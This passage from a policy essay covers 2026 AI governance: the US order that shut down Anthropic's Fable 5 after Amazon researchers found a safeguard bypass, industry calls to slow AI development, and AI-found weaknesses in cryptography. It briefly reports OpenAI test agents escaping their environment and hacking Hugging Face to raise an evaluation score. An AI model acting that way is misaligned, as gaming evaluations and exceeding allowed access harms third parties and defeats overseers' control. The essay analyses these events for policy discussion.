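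A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the company's safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Fable came with separate AI systems that checked for dangerous requests and passed them to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the restrictions on hacking. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the public release came less than three months after the company had found no existing safeguards sufficient.

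Anthropic had evidence that the new safeguards worked. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal bypass, a method that would unlock the model's dangerous abilities in general, and had not found one. But the British institute had made progress towards one in a short trial, and Anthropic acknowledged that it probably could not prevent such bypasses completely. It hoped to make them so slow and expensive to find that it could catch attackers first.

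The two June statements are hard to reconcile. Anthropic later wrote that people inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release, so the safeguards must have existed in some form on 2 June. Perhaps the company was still waiting for results and described unfinished work as work yet to be done. Even so, an official who had read the earlier post could reasonably have wondered what had changed in seven days.

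### The calls and the order

Amazon's researchers tested Fable that week, found a way past some of its safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a prearranged call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

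On Friday 12 June officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an export-control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it shut down both models for everyone by about ten that evening.

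The government had used export controls for years to keep advanced chips from China. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had never before used them to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation and advised AI companies to consider how they would determine their users' nationality.

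### Three accounts of the same day

Officials gave their side mostly through anonymous comments to reporters, and Sacks published a version on X. Amazon issued a short statement that confirmed almost nothing, so its side comes mainly from people familiar with the company. Anthropic published its own account and spoke through anonymous sources. The table below compares the three accounts, as reported by Axios, Nolan and Anthropic.

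| Question | Government | Amazon | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did officials learn of the bypass? | A trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic found it | Jassy raised it on a call about another subject, and officials sent him to Bessent | It understood that someone had shared one possible bypass with the government |
| How serious was it? | A threat to national security | Worrying, but so were the hacking abilities of every leading model | Narrow, and useless to anyone who already had other public models |
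| What happened before the order? | Officials spent hours asking for a repair or a withdrawal, and Amodei refused | No public account | A call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes to remove the models, with no details of the threat |
| Why did it end in an order? | Anthropic was overconfident and left no alternative | No public account | The government had misunderstood the finding |

The accounts agree that a bypass existed and that Anthropic did not want to withdraw Fable because of it. Amodei, who later that year called for a slowdown in AI development, argued on the phone that the finding was too narrow to justify a recall. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. The accounts differ most on how much warning the company had. They could both be roughly true if officials spent the morning asking for a voluntary withdrawal but did not call the matter a national security threat until the afternoon.

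More of the evidence about the bypass itself supports Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. Her opinion is weaker evidence because Anthropic chose to show her the report, but it fits Anthropic's later tests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's summary of those tests, reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Amazon's report describes Fable finding. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

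The government's best reply is that even a small gap can be a sign of larger ones. Anthropic had released the model three days earlier, relying on its safeguards, and another company's researchers had already bypassed some of them. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have repaired the gap or paused access. Officials did not know how much more a determined attacker might find. That uncertainty was a fair reason to ask for a repair and more tests, but whether it justified shutting down the model within hours is less clear.

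Semafor reported a more alarming reason, that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned this. If officials did suspect it, their silence is odd, because Anthropic was keeping thirty days of data on everyone's use of Fable to investigate this kind of misuse and could have searched it.

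### Amazon's position

Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors. It rented Anthropic computing power, sold Claude to its own cloud customers, and took part in Glasswing. It also developed competing AI models. The shutdown threatened the value of Amazon's investment just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and stopped Amazon from selling its customers the most capable Claude models. Amazon might have gained a little as a competitor, but it had more to lose from the order, which makes it unlikely that Jassy was trying to damage Anthropic.

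Jassy may not have volunteered the information either. An unnamed source familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the government had asked the company for its view of the new model. Amazon said only that governments often "seek our counsel" about security risks. Its researchers might have tested Fable because officials asked them to, or on their own before Jassy mentioned the result. If officials asked first, they were worried about the model before Amazon found anything.

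According to Nolan's sources, Jassy told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies, but the government acted against only one company. This looks like capture of a warning, since there is no sign that Jassy asked for Fable to be shut down. However, the sources were familiar with Amazon, which by then had good reason to distance itself from the shutdown.

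### How Anthropic's warnings counted against it

An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the bar Mythos had set. Any future model that reached it would have to go through the government first. Anthropic itself had drawn attention to that bar over the previous two months by telling the public that Mythos was much better at hacking than anything before it and that nobody knew how to release such a model safely.

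On 12 June the company had to argue that its safeguards made Fable comparable in risk to models already on the market. This is consistent with the earlier warnings, because safeguards can make a dangerous model acceptable. But it takes longer to explain, and an official who remembers only the warnings will conclude that a broken safeguard has made the dangerous model available. Oppenheimer's advisory committee had a similar difficulty in 1949, when it called the hydrogen bomb uniquely terrible and also argued that the country could do without one.

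Sacks's position had changed more than Anthropic's. In October he had accused the company of spreading fear, and in May he had helped to stop an executive order because he thought voluntary testing might turn into licensing. But in June he defended an order that removed a model from the market overnight, writing that the administration had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Even if Sacks was relying on Amazon's finding and not on Anthropic's word, officials would hardly have treated that finding as an emergency if they had thought Anthropic's account of Mythos was mostly marketing.

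The order was also poorly matched to the danger. An American criminal could use the bypass as easily as a foreign one, while Anthropic's foreign engineers lost access to the model they were supposed to repair. The order protected the public from American misuse only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. It covered Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but not Mythos Preview, which the same partners already had. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as nearly as capable. Officials probably chose export controls because they were already available and took effect immediately, not because nationality was the problem.

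Some people suspected that the June order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", citing mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied that the order was connected to this dispute. Dean Ball, who had worked briefly for the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. The public evidence is inconclusive, and officials who distrusted the company may also have feared its model.

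Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though Anthropic's tests indicated that it could reproduce everything in Amazon's report, and other companies would have noticed this when deciding how to describe their next models. The government pressed OpenAI to limit a new model later that month, but companies still have a reason to be less open if officials rely mainly on developers to tell them which models are dangerous.

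Anthropic had wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases. Its statement repeated this but asked for a transparent and fair process, set out in law and based on technical facts. The government's order came without such a process. This counts as capture of Anthropic's warning, since the company had not sought such a measure, but the order probably didn't increase the danger, because Fable came back with stricter safeguards.

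### The terms of its return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced three conditions (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. The company made further commitments in *Redeploying Fable 5*. It would give officials early access to new models that matter for national security, and to their safeguards, so they could test both before release. It would also quickly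 share information about serious bypasses, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic had also trained a new safeguard that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It still considered the finding minor, and the new safeguard also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic said government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the testers had reached that view about the old ones before 12 June, it is hard to see why the order was necessary, but Anthropic did not give the date.

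The government gained the most. Trump's executive order of 2 June had made testing voluntary and ruled out compulsory licences. By the end of the month Anthropic had promised the government early access to its most capable models, after seeing what could happen if it refused. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that this amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic had a strong reason to settle because it was preparing to sell shares, and, as Bove notes, investors now had to consider that the government could switch off its products.

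Anthropic also gained from this. It and other Glasswing partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is. The first of its four criteria is how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do. Amazon's finding would have scored low on this if Anthropic's tests were right. The criterion is sensible, since a bypass that reveals nothing new does little harm. But Sacks's old worry about regulatory capture applies better here than to the April warning, because some of the largest AI companies are writing a standard that governments may later use to judge them and their smaller competitors. Anthropic wants the eventual rules to be binding and to apply equally to every leading developer.

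### How allies read the order

In April Anthropic had written about a lead for the United States and its allies. The June order did not distinguish allies from other countries, so users in Britain lost access just as users in China would have. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 before they lost access. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warned against relying too much on American providers.

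French politicians drew the same lesson. Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for president in 2027, called the shutdown a "wake-up call". They and others wanted "sovereign AI", meaning models, computers and data under their own country's control. Nolan reports that the order intensified calls for it, which suggests that those calls had already begun.

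The politicians were right about the dependence. A foreign government's decision about one company had deprived their hospitals and laboratories of a tool for eighteen days, and nobody had consulted them. Building a competitive model at home would reduce this risk, but it would be expensive and take years. An agreement with Washington about notice and continued access might have protected users sooner, though an ally would have to trust the United States to honor it in an emergency.

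Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, went further and criticised Britain for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. An American order meant to keep a dangerous model out of foreign hands had become an argument for other countries to build their own and worry less about safety. Britain's record doesn't support that trade-off very well. Its AI Security Institute had tested both Mythos Preview and Fable 5 before the shutdown, so Britain knew more about the danger than most of its neighbours. That expertise did not keep British users connected, but Britain would need it to test an equally powerful model of its own.

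## The 2026 calls to slow down and the cryptography warning

Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos did not fully specify a remedy, and in June officials cited the danger to defend a shutdown that Anthropic opposed. In September several people in the industry warned of danger and explicitly called for restraint. That should make their warnings harder to repurpose, since anyone who cites one in support of speed has to disagree openly with its author. But opponents can still accept the danger and argue that it makes slowing down too risky, and a company can profit from restraint as well as from speed.

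### From a resignation to a three-step plan

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they were trying to get a higher score on a hacking evaluation, and OpenAI paused its own training because of the break-in. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, Fortune (2026) reports. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed it.

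Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, went further and resigned in early September. He accused AI companies of racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to start by agreeing limits on the use of AI to build better AI, perhaps followed by international agreements, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before he would have received his shares in the company. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though it doesn't show that he was right.

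On 12 September, Amodei published his own call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, and might soon outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar group of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the entire internet. The incident is solid evidence that agents can attack targets nobody gave them. His timeline is much more speculative, but he presented it as a worry, not a finding.

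He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading AI company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate.
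3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check that everyone was complying.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. He was not asking anyone to stop training models, but his position had still changed a lot since January. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that Amodei then considered a slowdown essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on without the democracies. Puel calls Anthropic's commitment the first that any AI laboratory had made without waiting for others, but a modest one.

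Amodei still used the race argument in the new essay, but as a limit on how far to slow down. Democracies could slow by no more than their lead over China, he wrote, or Chinese projects would pull ahead and endanger national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner had also wanted to use part of an American lead for safety, but only after a national effort to lengthen it, while Amodei wanted to start right away.

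Dario Amodei's rivals agreed within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work. Only Sam Altman made a new promise. In his reply, which Wheatley (2026) reprinted in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, he said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators access like an employee's.

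People agree on "pacing" more easily than on how to do it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what the word means in practice, so its supporters claim benefits it might not bring and its opponents attack plans nobody has proposed. Musk could endorse the essay without committing his company to anything.

### Who would gain from a slowdown

The Trump administration had rejected a pause before Amodei's essay appeared. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). David Sacks repeated the argument on the day the essay was published. He also dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The dare is hard to reconcile with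 his argument about China, since a voluntary slowdown would give China the same opening as a compulsory one. But it was a reasonable test of sincerity, because a company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage.

Outside the government, people disagreed about which country a slowdown would help. Leavy (2026) argued in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that it would help China. The state-run Global Times claimed that it would protect American dominance of the market. If American companies slow down and nothing else changes, Leavy is closer to the truth, because Chinese companies can use the time to catch up. The Global Times has a better case if the slowdown comes with measures that hold Chinese companies back. Amodei wanted such measures. In November he described his third step as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".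 This is consistent with his reasoning, since a longer lead leaves more room to slow down, but his plan for restraint therefore includes restrictions on rivals. A Chinese official could reasonably object to cooperating with a plan meant to keep China behind.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States has to keep up with China but thinks Amodei never explains what a Chinese lead would consist of. A slightly better model does not build drones or train the people who use them. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency, because he warns that AI may escape human control but assumes it would obey the Chinese government. This charge is a little unfair. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would also risk losing control, and that even if they avoided it, they would be able to dominate democracies militarily. The criticism that Amodei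 doesn't explain the Chinese lead is better, because how much risk is worth taking to prevent that lead depends on how dangerous it would be.

Other critics pointed to commercial motives. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) wrote that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, and he thinks all the proposals would benefit Anthropic. Altman, by contrast, announced that weekend that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The delay was costly if safety was the real reason, but companies delay share sales for many reasons. A company about to sell shares has reason to sound responsible and to avoid rules that would limit its growth, and both motives can exist alongside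 real fear.

Karpf's practical objection to the evaluators is stronger than his doubts about Amodei's priorities. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the law makes them. A company that invites evaluators can send them away. If the company pays them, they may go easy on it, and if somebody else pays them much less than the company's staff earn, many will eventually want jobs at the company. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron.

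The second step creates a prisoner's dilemma even for well-intentioned companies, because one that slows down alone may lose customers to the others. They could solve this by agreeing to slow down together, but antitrust law exists partly to stop the largest firms in an industry from agreeing to limit output, as a cartel does. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from that law a ruse. Even if the paper is wrong about the motive, the exemption may still be a reason to worry. Companies meeting to agree on a safety limit could also settle which of them stays ahead, and a smaller competitor excluded from the meeting would find it hard to tell whether they had. A limit set by a public agency would solve the same problem without requiring competitors to negotiate one.

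Many campaigners who shared Amodei's alarm wanted that. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders. The letter, published by ARI (2026), one of its signatories, asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards, to require independent audits, and to leave states free to go further.

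A month later, a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers leaked to the press. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress, and thought the draft might even create new legal obstacles to stopping the release of a dangerous model. If he read it correctly, Anthropic was using the alarm it had helped to raise to support a rule that would burden it less than the alternatives. This is the critics' best evidence, because it concerns what the company asked lawmakers to do and not what its chief executive might privately want.

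### Six weeks, or two to three days

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. He now wanted a law that required companies to assess the risks of new models, submit them to outside testing and admit evaluators. The law would let the government block dangerous models, including ones a company used only internally. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the abilities of later ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to do more in most areas. These requests were closer to the coalition's than the leaked bill had been, at least as Hashim described the bill.

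Anthropic had also acted on its own by delaying *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had paused new model launches and would try a 14-day version of the waiting period. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which was mainly meant to give the company time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

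Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Losing a full six weeks would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. But Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research. Researchers can presumably keep improving their methods during the delay, and the later run will benefit from what they learn.

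Lifland expected the waiting periods to cause a longer delay. If Anthropic kept to 14 days while AI takes over AI research, that research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The longer estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All the estimates come from the group's own model of AI progress and are very uncertain. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low.

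If the low figure is roughly right, a delay of a few days gives China very little, which weakens the claim that Anthropic has given it a gift, but it also gives the public very little extra time. Time may be the wrong measure for this particular step, because a model that is better protected against theft is safer even if it arrives no later. By Sacks's test, Anthropic voluntarily gave something up, but it has not yet slowed the development of dangerous abilities by much.

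Lifland's larger disagreement is about China. Amodei wrote that good choices could make the risks "very small" and that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown by the United States alone can't be enough. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing, so even his case for a pause includes a version of the race argument.

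### What governments agreed to

President Trump hosted the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, on a state visit in September. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents, and with encouraging further cooperation. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It doesn't limit what either country builds, so it is compatible with either a race or a slowdown.

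The White House also moved towards outside checks, although Trump was publicly rejecting calls to slow down that month. It issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei said advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force then gave leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The administration had in effect accepted part of Amodei's first step but not his reason for it, which was to make a slowdown verifiable.

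Congress was slower. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By early December, members had put forward three serious proposals on the most advanced models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The table gives the main differences, as Hashim and colleagues describe them.

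| Proposal | Sponsors | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for harm their models do to others unintentionally, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow; most measures would start after 18 months |

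Only the SAFE AI Act would clearly give the government power over the pace of development, the subject of the September warnings. Its 18-month delay is a problem for anyone who shares Amodei's worry about the next six to twelve months. The MONITOR Act would create the compulsory licensing that Sacks feared when he helped stop a voluntary testing order in May.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. A June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have done so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The first FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July, also promised to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The argument that state laws would make America lose the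 race had therefore become less influential among the people writing these bills. The warnings may have contributed, but so may the Hugging Face incident and the November elections, in which Democrats won control of both houses from January (Parekh, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, 2026). In Thierry Balzacq's terms for securitization, the people who called for a slowdown had won considerable moral support, but Congress had not yet given anyone a mandate to act on it.

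### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, so banks, hospitals and governments depend on it. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the discoveries were theirs. They wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models.

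The companies had told the government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and will not publish their methods, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. This secrecy is easier to justify than most, because describing the weakness would help an attacker exploit it. But the public must rely on officials and two companies to know how serious the problem is, and the officials were not consistent. The three federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in a separate notice the same day, called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). Both could be true if the danger is mainly to government secrets that must be kept for decades. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic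 say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no catastrophe was imminent. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

The remedy was a faster move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These methods rely on different mathematics, and the weaknesses do not affect the American government's standards for them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now, but they moved the deadline up to the first half of 2027 and plan to switch critical systems sooner.

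This is an argument for speeding up a defence. In the race argument, going faster lowers the chance that a rival wins but raises the chance of an accident. Replacing weak encryption reduces the damage whether a rival, a criminal or an escaped AI agent finds the weakness, and it has neither of those effects because it doesn't make any AI more capable. Dispersing American bombers in the 1950s had a similar advantage, since it made sense whether the Soviets had four missiles or 500. Still, engineers in a hurry make mistakes, and new encryption can't protect messages that somebody has already copied and stored in the hope of reading them later.

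The companies wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs" as a reason for everyone to upgrade. Someone else could use the same sentence to argue for finding as many weaknesses as possible before China does. That would speed up the dangerous capability, and whoever proposed it would also have to argue that the new attacks would stay in safe hands.

The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause on 5 December. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they had restricted access to the findings. The companies also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

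Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography, argued against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She wanted careful disclosure, but argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which supports her argument. If Chinese models are six to twelve months behind, a Chinese laboratory might make similar discoveries during 2027, when many organisations will probably still be using the old encryption. Like the race argument, hers assumes that others will make the same advances anyway, but it is stronger here because defenders can respond to a discovery by replacing the broken encryption. It would be weaker if no replacement were ready.

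A pause can also serve the institution that asks for it. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it would benefit from a weakness that only it and two companies understood. But the agency publicly urged people to stop using the affected encryption, and it can read much less once they do. That counts against the suspicion that it wanted to keep the weakness for spying.

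## Does the public accept the race argument?

American politicians who say the country must build dangerous AI before China does often speak as though the public agreed. A securitizing move needs an audience that accepts it, and voters are an obvious one. Most voters seem to accept part of the argument. They would like the United States to lead in AI, and many want to keep the technology from China, but few want to give up safety rules to go faster.

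### Three messages about an arms race

The most direct test is an old experiment that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at the Oxford research centre GovAI, published in January 2019, according to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 Americans and selected 2,000 who matched the adult population in age, gender, race and education, according to GovAI's *Appendix A*. All of them read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. About a quarter read nothing more, and the others each read one of three messages, which GovAI's *Appendix B* prints in full.

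The message on national advantage called for much more government spending to stay ahead of China, and quoted a leaked memo that compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project. The message on the danger of an arms race warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not understand or control. It ended with Elon Musk's remark that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. The message on common humanity repeated that warning word for word, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation or, with proper management, a benefit to the world.

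Everyone then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this "may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that it should "work hard to cooperate with China" to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some of its advantages. The table shows the weighted results.

| Message | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
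|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| National advantage | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Danger of an arms race | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The message about national advantage did not increase support for military AI. However, even participants who saw no message had read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measured the effect of adding an argument to that claim, not the effect of the claim itself.

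Only the message on the danger of an arms race had a detectable effect. GovAI reports that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. That figure is the relative fall in an average score, for which the researchers counted "strongly agree" as 2 and "strongly disagree" as −2. The published answers imply that the average fell from about 0.61 to about 0.45, which is about 4 per cent of the length of the scale. The share who agreed fell by three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six.

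Even this small effect may not be real. The message on common humanity contained the same warning and changed almost nothing, so the difference is due either to Musk's remark or to chance. The researchers compared three messages on two statements, which makes six comparisons. Even if none of the messages worked, six comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold would have up to about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one apparent effect.

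People's answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Someone who wanted to cooperate with China was about as likely as anyone else to want more military AI. GovAI also states that 29 per cent of those who favoured cooperation favoured investment. Both figures imply that many people wanted both, but they are hard to reconcile. Nearly half of the sample agreed with each statement, so if the answers were unrelated, close to half of those who favoured cooperation would also have favoured investment.

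Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment in 2025 or 2026, although Americans now know far more about AI than they did in 2018. In the closest recent study, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary AI policies that differed in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if it aimed at safety, and Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. But the choice was between safety and innovation in general, so nobody had to decide whether to accept a Chinese lead, which is the choice that makes the race argument difficult to answer.

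### Separate questions and forced choices

Recent polls have asked Americans about AI and China in two ways. Some ask how important it is for the United States to lead, as in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). An AP-NORC Center poll, reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), asked about several government priorities one by one. Other polls make people choose between priorities, as in the Change Research survey described in Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) and AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The AP-NORC figures in the table come from an Associated Press story in Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

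| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | How important is it, from 0 to 10, for the US to be the world leader in AI? | 72% gave 6 or more; 37% gave 10 |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important is it "for the U.S. to be the world's leader" in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very; 34% somewhat; 22% not too or not at all |
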